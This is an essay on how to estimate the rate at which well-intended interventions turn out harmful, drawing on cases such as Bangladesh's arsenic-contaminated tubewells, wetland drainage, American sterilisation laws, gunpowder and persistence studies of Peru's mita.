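# Estimating Base Rates of Sign Error in Interventions over Long Horizons

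## What a sign error is and what a base rate of it would measure

A sign error is an intervention that someone judged beforehand to be better than the alternative but that turned out to be worse. It can be a medical treatment, public health campaign, social programme, charitable gift or law. The sign-error rate is the share of interventions in a defined class that are sign errors. People choosing between interventions want to know this rate so they can judge the risk that their choice will turn out worse than the alternative.

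From the 1970s to the 1990s the government of Bangladesh, UNICEF, the World Bank and other funders paid for an estimated 8.6 million shallow tubewells, narrow pipes with a hand pump on top, so that villagers could stop drinking pond water that gave their children diarrhoea. Nobody tested the wells for arsenic, and some 20 million people turned out to be drinking water above the government's arsenic limit. From 1999 a national campaign led about a fifth of the population to change their source of water. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, compared households within the same villages and found child mortality 46% higher among families the campaign had given a reason to switch. They attributed this to replacement sources that were farther away and dirtier.

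### The four parts of the definition

Whether the wells, or the campaign against them, count as sign errors depends on four things. There must be a prior judgement, made before the results came in, that the intervention was better than the alternative. The alternative, or comparator, is what people would have done, or what would have happened, without the intervention. The horizon is the period over which one counts consequences. The standard is the measure for judging which outcome is worse, such as deaths, money or total welfare.

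Take an invented town beside a river. Its council can build a flood wall, leave the river alone, or buy out the houses on the low ground and move the residents. The engineers expect the wall to do best, on lives and on money, in the short run and the long, and the council builds it. Suppose we could see where each option leads (the money column includes what the town spends on the wall or the houses):

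| Option | Deaths by year 10 | Money lost by year 10 | Deaths by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 2 | $40 million | 20 |
| Leave the river alone | 5 | $30 million | 15 |
| Buy out the houses | 1 | $60 million | 3 |

At year 10, the wall is a success compared with leaving the river alone, because two people have died instead of five. By year 50, it has caused five more deaths than leaving the river alone, because families built homes behind it and one year the water came over the top. Compared with the buy-out at year 10, the wall has led to one more death. Measured in money instead of deaths, it is $10 million worse than doing nothing. Whether there is a sign error also depends on the prior judgement. If the engineers had warned that the wall would increase deaths by year 50, and the council had built it anyway to please voters, the same people would have died, but there would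 be no sign error because the harm was foreseen.

The sign of the effect in Bangladesh also depends on the comparison. The original wells may well have been a gain compared with pond water, but they were a loss compared with wells tested for arsenic. *Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh* (Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues, 2002) still described the switch from pond water to wells as one of the developing world's great public health successes. The horizon matters too, because arsenic works slowly. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) called the episode the largest poisoning of a population in history. It reported that skin lesions usually appear after about ten years and skin cancer after more than twenty, so a count that stopped in year five would have missed nearly all of the damage.

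Whether the campaign to abandon the wells helped or harmed also depends on whose deaths one counts. Buchmann and colleagues studied 12,277 children in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district, and relied on the fact that arsenic varies almost at random from one backyard to the next. Child mortality was nearly the same in contaminated and clean households before the campaign and diverged right after it. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) describes a two-decade study of nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar, another part of the country. Those whose arsenic levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high. These adults were not randomly assigned to cleaner water, however, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, and Buchmann and colleagues found in their own data that switching raised adult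 mortality as well as child mortality. Judging the campaign as a whole would require settling that disagreement and then weighing the effects on children against those on adults.

### Trials, estimates and null results

The comparator's outcome is the hard part of any such verdict, because it never happened. Researchers get closest to it with a randomised trial, in which they assign people (or schools, or villages) by lot to the intervention or to a control group. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so the control group's later outcomes stand in for what would have happened without the intervention. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting trials, describes well-run trials as the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare interventions. The guideline asks researchers to report the comparator,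 each outcome and when they measured it, and all harms in each group. A trial report that follows it therefore states the comparator, horizon and standard. The prior judgement is harder to recover, since people often run a trial because they are unsure.

Trialists summarise the difference between the groups as an effect size. They divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average, to put outcomes in different units on one scale. If test scores have an SD of 15 points and the pupils in a programme finish 3 points ahead of the controls, the effect size is 0.2 SD. If they finish 3 points behind, it is −0.2 SD. The term "sign error" comes from that minus sign.

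An estimate from a few hundred people can be off by a good deal through chance, so researchers put a confidence interval around it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with p-values (the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect), though many still overstate how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true effect.

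When a study's interval runs from harm to benefit, say from −0.1 to +0.3 SD, the study has a null result, meaning its estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A null result is not a sign error, but it doesn't rule out harm. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise several large replication projects for treating two non-significant studies of the same effect as a successful replication, since anyone can produce that outcome by making the samples small enough. Counting null results as "no harm" will therefore tend to understate the sign-error rate, and the smaller the studies, the more harm the count can miss.

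### Bad luck and bad bets

People also confuse a sign error with a bad decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die of it. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the stated risks were the same. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when it turned out well.

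Suppose an operation kills 8% of the men who have it, a survivor gains five years of life, and a man who dies on the table loses ten. The operation is then worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8 years on average, so it is the right choice even though eight men in every hundred end up worse off. If the true death rate were 40%, the average would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 year. The operation would then be a bad choice from the start, although 60 patients in every hundred would still gain from it.

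An observer cannot tell from one patient's death which of these two operations he had, but can tell from the outcomes of a hundred patients, because about eight deaths are likely with one operation and about forty with the other. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition. Each draw gives some information about the proportion of red cards, but this information is available "only within a sequence of similar decisions, not in a single decision." A record of outcomes can therefore show that a class of interventions was a bad bet. Judging whether a particular failure was bad luck, or whether the people responsible should have known better, also requires knowing what they believed at the time.

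The two operations also show that a rate of harm below one half is not enough to make an intervention worthwhile, because the size of the gains and losses matters as much as their frequency. The rate also depends on what counts as a case. If each patient is a case, the safer operation has a sign-error rate of 8%. If the case is the operation as a hospital offers it to everyone who needs it, the average effect is positive and there is no error. Trials measure averages over groups, so a rate that comes from trials is a rate for programmes and does not show how many individuals they hurt.

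The 8% in the bypass example is a base rate, the share of a group that has some property. One can know it before learning anything particular about the next member. The group is called the reference class. Patients at one hospital, or men of 55 with no other illness, may die at a quite different rate from bypass patients in general, and one man can belong to all three classes. Anyone who applies a sign-error rate to a new programme must also choose a reference class.

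Anyone estimating a base rate of sign error also needs a representative list of past cases. Publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking or welcome results to be published more often than others, can distort that list. When a programme's developers withhold a disappointing trial, the published record contains fewer sign errors than occurred.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Somebody could measure the consequences discussed so far within a lifetime. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) considers all of an act's consequences, for all time. Suppose I stop to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of our journeys, and of the journeys of the people we get in the way of. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then a consequence of my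 stopping, as is the absence of everything the other child would have done.

G. E. Moore suggested, and J. J. C. Smart later maintained, that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on my act grows with each generation. The effects don't cancel out either. She models them as a random walk, a series of independent steps that are each equally likely to be good or bad. After n steps, the typical distance from zero is proportional to the square root of n. Suppose the help I gave the old lady is worth ten times as much as any one later effect. The total, including that help, is negative in about 16% of cases after 100 later effects, about 46% after 10,000, and almost exactly 50% after a million. Greaves concludes that a verdict based on foreseeable effects still holds in only roughly 50% of cases once the rest of the consequences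 are counted.

Greaves does not think the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady should trouble anyone. A decision has to rest on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If the two deserve equal credence, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and the decision depends on the foreseeable good. James Lenman had objected that this relies on a principle of indifference (give equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not separate), and that the principle contradicts itself. For example, the probability that a book of unknown colour is red is one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but 1/n if they are n colours. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle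 is false but argues that some restricted version must be true, because reasoning about coin tosses and the statistics of medical trials depends on it. She calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness.

In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act tend systematically to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have ranked it near the top for averting deaths among children under five. But the nets also affect the size of the population, because survivors grow up and have children, and lower child mortality changes how many children other families have. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it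 has too few. Some people also worry that outside money for health services lets governments neglect them. Indifference gives no answer here because an argument about overpopulation isn't cancelled by a symmetrical opposite, as the dictator story is.

Greaves is tentative about what follows. One option is to represent the person's state of mind by a set of probability functions, some favouring the nets and some not, which may make it indeterminate whether giving to the charity is permissible. A sceptic can reply that a rational person will settle on one probability and act on it. Greaves also admits that going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree and giving up caffeine have the same structure, and that most people live with the arbitrariness in those decisions without much distress. Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction itself fails and that the simple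 cases are more troubling than Greaves allows.

### What people hope a base rate would settle

A sign-error rate would be most useful for bednets. If side effects that the evaluators had left out reversed the verdict on only one in twenty comparable programmes, a donor would have a reason to set the population argument aside that reflection on symmetry cannot provide.

Some people therefore hope that the rate is low enough to justify action. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them even though they cannot foresee how any one act will turn out. As Burch-Brown acknowledges, the argument works only if the events behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution, as dice and climate do. There is some dispute about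 which events qualify.

A rate near one half would seem to support the opposite case. In *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), Elgin argues on statistical grounds that an act's foreseeable consequences are an extremely poor indicator of how good its consequences are overall, and presents this as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. Greaves's treatment of the simple cases weakens the objection, because reversals that are pure noise can push the rate to one half without changing the expected value of helping the old lady. The case for an intervention would be damaged if the neglected effects tended to count against it, or if the reversals, however rare, were much larger than the successes.

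On another view, no such rate can be measured. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, holds that people conceive of the distant consequences of their acts so coarsely, and of some not at all, that they cannot justifiably call one act's total consequences better than another's, even in expectation. If that is right, nobody can classify past cases as successes or errors by their total consequences. Rates could still be measured by narrower standards, such as deaths within twenty years, but what they imply about total consequences would be open to question.

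Estimating the rate involves several decisions, roughly in this order. One chooses the standard by which an outcome counts as harm, then decides how to treat unresolved cases, where nobody knows how the comparator would have turned out. The next decision is which sample to use. Large collections of trials are better than lists of famous backfires, which can't give a rate because their cases were chosen for having backfired. One still has to remove the apparent harms in the trials that are due to chance. The estimate also depends on when outcomes are measured. Some effects fade, some estimates shrink as studies accumulate, and a few programmes look worse decades later, such as the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which gave counselling to boys in Massachusetts. Beyond the reach of any follow-up, the only evidence is forecasts and the record of how often a newly noticed consideration has overturned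 an old verdict. After gathering these different kinds of rates, one picks a reference class for the new intervention and uses the resulting number to estimate its expected value. Work on AI safety is a demanding test of this procedure, since its history is short and much of its claimed value lies in the far future.

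## Choosing the standard by which an outcome counts as harm

Before coding a past intervention as a success or an error, a researcher has to decide whose values to judge the outcome by. They could be the interveners' own values, in which case an outcome counts as harm if it would have disappointed them. They could also be today's values, or the values a person would hold after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and unlimited time to think.

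### What each standard offers and what it costs

Judging outcomes by the interveners' own values suits anyone who wants to know how far to trust a forecast. A donor who buys bednets to prevent deaths, for example, would like to know how often people with a clear aim brought about the opposite. But used alone, this standard would count a genocide that went to plan as a success if its perpetrators sincerely believed it would improve the human condition in the long run. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, supposes that some Nazis believed this about their actions.

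Judging outcomes by today's values avoids that verdict, and a coder can apply those values to every case in the same way. A donor will also use them when deciding what to do next. But they go out of date, so a person coding events in 1925 would have produced a different list of errors from a person coding the same events in 2025.

Ideal reflection comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether something was *really* worse. In *AMA*, an online question session, DiGiovanni, who holds that we are clueless about total consequences, judges an intervention by the expected value that one's "idealized self" would give it. But nobody can consult that self, and DiGiovanni concedes that people who cannot specify how it would add up the consequences will struggle to argue that it would prefer one act to another. Different people's idealized selves may also disagree. According to *Williams on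 Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams above) thought that no amount of argument can bring somebody to care about the welfare of others. If so, two people who start with different concerns could both reflect perfectly and still reach different conclusions.

### Draining the wetlands

In the mid-nineteenth century Congress gave the states tens of millions of acres of swamp to drain, but little drainage followed. Drainage districts, which states authorised between 1859 and 1912, were more successful. These were elected local bodies that could tax landowners and dig ditches across their land. Edwards and Thurman (2025), in *Creating American Farmland*, compared naturally wet counties with drier ones in the same state, before and after each law. They found that the laws raised land values in the wet counties by 20–37%, or $16.8–18.7 billion in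 2020 dollars. Of an estimated 215 million acres of wetland at colonisation, 124 million had been lost by 2019, mostly to farming.

Judged by the drainers' aims, draining the wetlands looks like a success. They gave little or no thought to habitat, flood control or water quality, and the effects now include algal blooms in lakes and a zone of oxygen-starved water in the Gulf of Mexico. But people's aims cover only part of what they value. Congress made the first of its land grants largely to control flooding on the Mississippi, so its members would have minded if drainage made floods worse. *Wetlands, Flooding, and the Clean Water Act* (Taylor and Druckenmiller, 2022) estimates that the average hectare of wetland lost between 2001 and 2016 cost society $1,840 a year in flood damage, and over $8,000 in developed areas.

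Edwards and Thurman estimate that the district laws converted at most about 11 million acres (4.4 million hectares) directly from wetland to farmland. Spread over that area, the gain in land value is about $4,000 a hectare, which flood damage at the recent average rate would exceed in a little over two years. This comparison is very rough, because flood damage varies a great deal from place to place, and water from a drained field in central Iowa may not reach anybody's house. Still, it means that drainage could be an error by the drainers' own values.

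The case against drainage is stronger by today's values. In a presentation on the flood estimates, Druckenmiller (2022) reports that Americans say they would pay more than $65,000 a hectare to conserve wetlands. At that price, drainage was a large error. But survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and a hectare of wetland is presumably worth more now that over half of the total is gone.

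### Sterilisation laws

Thirty-one American states ran programmes that sterilised almost 70,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. North Carolina's lasted until 1977. The U.S. Supreme Court (1927) upheld Virginia's law, writing that it was "better for all the world" to stop the "manifestly unfit" from having children. According to the DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (1)*, the state argued that heredity plays an important part in "insanity, imbecility, &c." and that people in institutions could safely go free and support themselves once they could no longer have children.

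Ten years earlier the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, himself a eugenicist, had worked out how slowly such a policy would act (Aylward and McGuire, *Defective data*, 2025). Like almost all geneticists of the time, he assumed that "mental deficiency" came from a recessive gene, so that it appeared only in people who inherited a faulty copy from both parents. If a fraction q of all copies are faulty, q² of the population has the condition. If nobody with the condition has children, the fraction of faulty copies in the next generation is q/(1 + q), so 1/q rises by 1.

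If one person in 100 has the condition, q is 1/10 and 1/q is 10. To reach one person in 1,000, 1/q must rise to about 32, which takes 22 generations. The next tenfold cut takes 68 generations and the one after that 216. Punnett concluded there would be no real progress for about 8,000 years. In 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher replied that the same assumptions imply a fall of 17.4% in the first generation alone (from 1 in 100 to 1 in 121), and more if people with the condition tend to marry each other. Britain's Eugenics Society, which was campaigning to legalise voluntary sterilisation, handed out thousands of copies of Fisher's article. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called the 17.4% figure an absurdity. Only about one in twenty of the people certified as deficient had parents who were also certified, so sterilising everyone certified could cut the numbers by 5% at most.

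The American programmes could not have achieved even that. At one person in 100, about 1.2 million Americans would have had the condition in 1930. The 70,000 operations, spread over decades, equalled fewer than 6% of that number. By Fisher's arithmetic, they would have reduced the condition's frequency by about 1%. The laws therefore did almost nothing for heredity by their advocates' own values, and it is unresolved whether they saved enough money on institutions to count as a success by those values. By today's values they were a grave wrong whatever they saved, because the state took away people's ability to have children. They were almost certainly also wrong by the standard of ideal reflection, though perhaps for a different reason. *Eugenic Values* (1998) argues that eugenics shares its moral dilemmas with much of public health and that the critical issue is distributive justice.

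### Conversion by force

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do the most good for the far future. They would probably not have thought of the value of science, or of bringing forward the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might instead have backed attempts to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Williams's examples include crusaders and conquistadors who did much the same, killing in the name of a God they called good and just.

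Forced conversion is an error by today's values, but whether it was an error by the interveners' own values depends on whether conversion saves souls. If it does, they may have done more good than anyone in history, and if it doesn't, they killed people for nothing, which would have horrified them. This is a factual disagreement that no count of outcomes can settle, so a coder has to mark the case unresolved or bring in a view about religion.

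| Intervention | Interveners' own values | Today's values | Ideal reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining wetlands | Success on farmland; unresolved once flood damage counts | Error, at the price Americans say they would pay | Unknown |
| Sterilisation laws | Almost no effect on heredity; effect on public costs unresolved | Error | Almost certainly an error |
| Forced conversion | Unresolved | Error | Error, unless it saves souls |

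### Surprising facts and changed values

An outcome can look harmful in hindsight because the facts surprised the interveners or because values changed. It was a surprise if they would have called off the plan had they seen the full outcome in advance, whereas values changed if they would have gone ahead and only later generations object. Wetland drainage involved both, since the drainers would have minded the floods but many of them would not have cared about the loss of habitat.

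Something like this test took place in Britain. By October 1930, Fisher observed, most members of the Eugenics Society's sterilisation committee were afraid to mention the 17% figure, and the next edition of their pamphlet left it out. After Parliament rejected their bill in 1931, they kept campaigning, but now argued that poor people should have the same access to the operation as rich people. They still supported the policy after they had stopped relying on the prediction they had used to justify it. People who restate their aims like this can make almost any result look like a success, so a coder who uses the interveners' own values should take them from documents written before the results came in.

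Some of today's objections to sterilisation were also raised at the time, so "today's values" can mean values that people argued for then but that did not prevail. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913) said that sterilisation would take away a natural right "as old as the human race", and *Eugenic Legislation* (1915) reported the view of researchers at the University of Washington that some of the American laws were so out of date biologically as to be "worse than useless".

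Some philosophers think false beliefs cause much of the harm that we blame on bad values. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that practical ethics pays too much attention to finding sound principles and too little to the false factual beliefs that undermine them. Forst (2021), in *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, doubts that principles and factual beliefs can be separated so neatly, and asks how firmly a person can grasp justice while blind to actual injustice. An official who believed without checking that Carrie Buck, the woman in the 1927 case, would have "defective" children had a false belief, but one who cared more about her might have checked.

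### Is a change of values evidence of error?

Williams argues that our society is probably doing serious wrong on a large scale without knowing it, because nearly every past society did and we are in much the same position. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams adds that there are many separate ways to go wrong. If we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent propositions, such as that the incarceration rate is not a moral catastrophe, our confidence that all 15 are true should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams says it makes no difference whether a mistake is moral or factual. A person who favoured genocide as a just punishment and one who favoured it because of an imaginary conspiracy supported the same project.

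The argument assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths people can get wrong. Someone who denies this can say that values simply changed. When two generations contradict each other, even a realist can infer only that at least one is mistaken, and needs a further reason to think it was the earlier one.

Williams's calculation also differs from a sign-error rate because it gives the chance that *at least one* of a society's practices is badly wrong. With 15 practices and a 5% chance of error in each, the expected share of bad practices is only 5%. So a person can consistently believe that our society is probably committing some moral catastrophe and that any particular programme is probably fine.

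Greaves and MacAskill raise their medieval example as an objection to strong longtermism, their view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's most important decisions. The worry is that we, like the medieval donor, have missed what matters. They reply that whether a decision is rational depends on what the person knows at the time, and that the calculation can include a catch-all state for unknown possibilities. This is a reasonable defence of the donor's rationality, but it does not establish how often rational donors do harm. That frequency still matters to the donor, since Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness can affect which probabilities are reasonable.

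The case against counting changed values is that a rate combining them with mistaken predictions measures neither. Suppose that of 100 past programmes, 10 disappointed the people who ran them and another 20 went to plan but now strike us as wrong. The combined rate of 30% is too high for a donor who wants to know whether bednets will prevent deaths. It is too low for a donor who wants to know how often later generations condemn what their ancestors did and who thinks most of the unchanged verdicts will eventually change. The combined rate will also tend to rise with the horizon even if forecasts get no worse, because values have had longer to change since 1850 than since 1990.

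This is a good reason to keep the two numbers separate, but not to discard either. If Williams is right, the 20 programmes matter as much as the 10.

### Several outcomes, one sign

Most interventions have several effects. By year 10, the flood wall in the invented town of the previous section had saved three lives and cost $10 million more compared with leaving the river alone. The same outcomes can count as a success or a sign error, depending on how much money the town would give up to save a life. The wall is a success if that amount is above about $3.3 million and a sign error if it is below.

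A coder could avoid choosing weights by calling a programme harmful if it does worse on any measure, but the estimated rate of harm would then depend mainly on how many outcomes the researchers had measured. If a programme has ten independent outcomes, each with a 10% chance of going the wrong way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

At a discount rate r, a life saved or lost t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of one today. Between years 10 and 50 the wall led to eight more deaths than leaving the river alone. For simplicity, suppose the three lives are saved in year 5 and the eight are lost in year 40. Without discounting, the wall causes a net loss of five lives. At 4% a year, the three lives count as 2.5 and the eight as 1.7, so the wall has a net benefit. The net effect changes sign at a discount rate of about 2.8%.

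One reason to discount future money is that people can invest money they have now, but discounting lives merely because they come later is a judgement about value, which economists call pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill set the rate of pure time preference at zero, as almost all moral philosophers do, and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. In a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate. At 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today.

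### Fixing the standard before coding

Anyone estimating a sign-error rate should write the standard down before looking at any outcomes. It should state whose values apply, which outcomes count, how much weight each one gets and what the discount rate is. Even an honest coder who leaves these open until the results are in can drift towards weights that make a favourite programme look good.

The coder then judges every case under each standard and reports a separate rate for each, along with the number of unresolved cases. Some cases will be unresolved because nobody knows what would have happened without the intervention. For ideal reflection, it is better to vary the weights over the range that thoughtful people defend and report how far the rate moves, because a single rate would imply false precision.

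Finally, the coder lists the cases whose verdict changes with the standard and gives the reason for each change. Wetland drainage would be listed with a note that its verdict depends on flood damage and the value of habitat. A reader who values corn production more than marshes can then recode the case and recalculate the rate.

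## Coding cases where nobody knows what would have happened otherwise

Many cases stay unresolved even after a coder has chosen the standard. History seldom provides a control group. Other changes were usually under way at the same time, and any of them may explain the outcome. Someone else might also have done the same thing anyway (replacement), in which case the intervention changed only who did it and when. Finally, the year in which the coder stops counting is arbitrary but can decide the sign, as it did for the flood wall.

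### Gunpowder and the elixir of life

Chinese alchemists of the Tang dynasty (618–907) heated minerals together to try to make an elixir of life. A Taoist text usually dated to the ninth century warns that some people had heated sulphur, saltpetre and an arsenic mineral with honey, and that the fire burnt their hands and faces and the house where they worked. By 1044 a Chinese military handbook contained recipes for gunpowder, and by the 1320s Europeans had guns. Alchemists trying to prevent death had helped to invent a new weapon, which looks like an obvious sign error.

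The Chinese alchemists' elixirs are easy to code as an error when judged by the health of the people who swallowed them. The elixirs often contained mercury or arsenic, and historians think they poisoned several Tang emperors. The comparator is clear because it is the same people without the elixirs. Gunpowder is much harder to code because the verdict depends on several claims about a world without the alchemists.

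Nobody knows how soon somebody else would have discovered gunpowder if the alchemists hadn't. Suppose it would have taken another 50 years, and everything that followed would have happened in the same order, 50 years later. Without the alchemists, the world at any end date would then be missing only the last 50 years of gunpowder's effects, so those effects are the alchemists' contribution. The 50 years before 1650 include the Thirty Years' War and almost no blasting in mines, which was first recorded in 1627. The 50 years before 1800 include several large wars but also decades of routine blasting for mines and canals. The sign could differ between the two dates.

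The verdict also depends on how many people would have died in wars without guns. The An Lushan rebellion devastated China in the 750s, before armies used gunpowder, and in most wars before the twentieth century disease killed more soldiers than weapons did. Guns added few deaths if they mainly replaced swords and arrows, but they may have added many if they made it possible to conquer other continents. Cannon also let kings knock down the castles of rebellious nobles, which may have reduced private warfare. A coder who expects a long delay and thinks guns made wars deadlier will call the invention harmful, while one who expects a short delay and gives more weight to mining and stronger states may not. Neither has evidence that should convince the other, so the case is unresolved.

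### What economists can measure over centuries

Economists have tried to find comparators for old events through persistence studies, which compare present-day conditions in places where something happened with those in similar places where it didn't. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) examines the *mita*, a system of forced mining labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. The mita was never meant to help the people it drafted, so it would not enter a sample of well-meant interventions, but the study shows how hard it is to establish a comparator even with good data.

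Dell compared districts on either side of the mita's boundary. According to MIT News, she chose an area where towns on both sides grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition. Household consumption was about 25% lower in the former mita districts, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common. Dell attributed these gaps to land ownership and public services. The mita districts had fewer large landowners and less education, and still have worse road connections.

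Nathan Nunn (2008) found that African countries that lost more people to the slave trades are poorer today. *Persistence: A Critical Review* (2023) reran that analysis and six others. Countries one standard deviation apart in slave exports differed by about half a standard deviation in income. But the sample was very small, and the estimated causal effect disappeared after controlling for how prosperous the countries had been before colonisation. Across the seven studies, the average correlation was 0.28 SD, while the estimates based on natural experiments averaged 0.11 SD. The review calls both averages naive and leaves open whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or grow.

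The most damaging criticism, from Kelly (2019) in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, is that standard errors are too small when they ignore the resemblance between neighbouring places. Rich towns tend to be near other rich towns, and medieval heresy trials were also clustered. Variables clustered like this will often correlate by chance, positively or negatively. Two hundred neighbouring towns therefore contain much less information than 200 unrelated ones.

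Kelly tested how much this matters by generating pairs of unrelated random maps and regressing one on the other at 200 random points. The usual measure of significance is the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers treat values above about 2 as significant at the 5% level. When the correlation between places fell to nearly zero over about three-tenths of the map's width, nearly half of the regressions passed that test, and the correct threshold would have been 5.5. With the Peruvian towns from Dell's study, half of the random maps gave a difference across the mita boundary with a t-statistic above 7.5. Kelly then replaced either the historical variable or the modern outcome with random maps in 27 persistence studies from four leading economics journals, and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust.

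Kelly's follow-up, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), added controls for broad geographical trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically fell by more than half. In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), Voth questioned the validity of the critiques and concluded that persistence is real, but granted that misattribution and p-hacking (trying analyses until one comes out significant) are common problems. Kelly's 2019 test can also be criticized for using the first regression in each paper, which usually had few control variables.

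Conley and Kelly (2024) dealt with that complaint by using the regressions with the most controls. They re-tested 30 studies, adding a flexible surface to absorb geographical trends and treating each map as only a handful of large regions. Most of the original papers had reported p-values of around 0.001 or lower. In the re-tests, only two results were significant at 5%, and the p-value for Dell's consumption result was 0.19. With four regions, the t-statistic has to exceed 3.2, so a real effect of moderate size could easily fail the new test. Conley and Kelly say the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

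The results on sign are the most relevant to a coder. In 18 of 27 studies, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction from the study's overall estimate. Chance alone would produce some of these reversals, because each region holds only part of the data. If the true effect equals one standard error of the overall estimate and the map has three equal regions, at least one region will show the wrong sign about 63% of the time. The reversals therefore show that many of these studies establish a sign only weakly, not that history had opposite effects in different places.

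Both sides now use better tools. According to *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), Müller and Watson showed in 2024 that variables that drift across a map, as a random walk drifts through time, produce the same false correlations long known from time series. Becker, Boll and Voth, one of whom is a main defender of persistence studies, provide software for detecting and correcting the problem in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (2026).

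### The mita's missing boundary

Better standard errors do not correct a wrong comparison group. *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (Abad and Maurer, 2025) describes a study of 500 indigenous settlements across Peru, some of them subject to the mita, a colonial forced-labour draft. The population of the mita settlements fell during the first century but recovered before independence, and Abad and Maurer found no long-run effect on literacy, land ownership, road density or light at night. Dell had classified whole colonial provinces as subject to the mita or exempt. Abad and Maurer traced individual settlements and found the two kinds mixed together, with no clear boundary. If they are right, Dell's comparison group included towns that had been subject to the mita. They report that Dell disagrees with their interpretation.

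Migration blurred the comparison further, because people who moved to a new community no longer had to serve. Abad and Maurer acknowledge that forced labour may have damaged Peru as a whole, for example by strengthening discrimination against indigenous people. Comparing districts within Peru could not detect such damage, because it would have affected both groups. The estimated effect also depends on the end date, since Agüero and Campanario (2023) found that the penalty for living in the former mita area had worsened over the previous two decades, but that cash transfers had eliminated it among the youngest and poorest households.

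Persistence studies rely on a causal chain, set out in *LATE for History* (2021), in which a historical accident changes some condition, such as how far people trust each other, and that change partly survives and affects the present. Wittenberg (2026), in *A Note on Persistence in Studies of Effects*, draws on work by Casey and Klemp to point out that researchers rarely estimate how much of the change survived, which is needed to judge the size of the long-run effect. Suppose a massacre lowered trust in a village by 10 points, of which 2 remain today, and each point of trust is worth 1% of income. The village is now 2% poorer because of the massacre, and applying the 1% to all 10 points would overstate the loss fivefold.

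### Bounds on the rate

A coder with many unresolved cases can still estimate a range for the sign-error rate. The economist Charles Manski developed a general approach to missing data in which the researcher first calculates the range consistent with the data, assuming nothing about the missing cases, and then shows how far each added assumption narrows that range.

Suppose that of 100 past interventions, 10 were harmful, 50 were beneficial and 40 are unresolved. The sign-error rate is 10% if none of the 40 did harm and 50% if all of them did. If *h* is the share of harmful cases and *u* the share of unresolved ones, the rate lies between *h* and *h* + *u*. Adding more cases in the same proportions doesn't narrow this range, because we still don't know what would have happened without the unresolved interventions.

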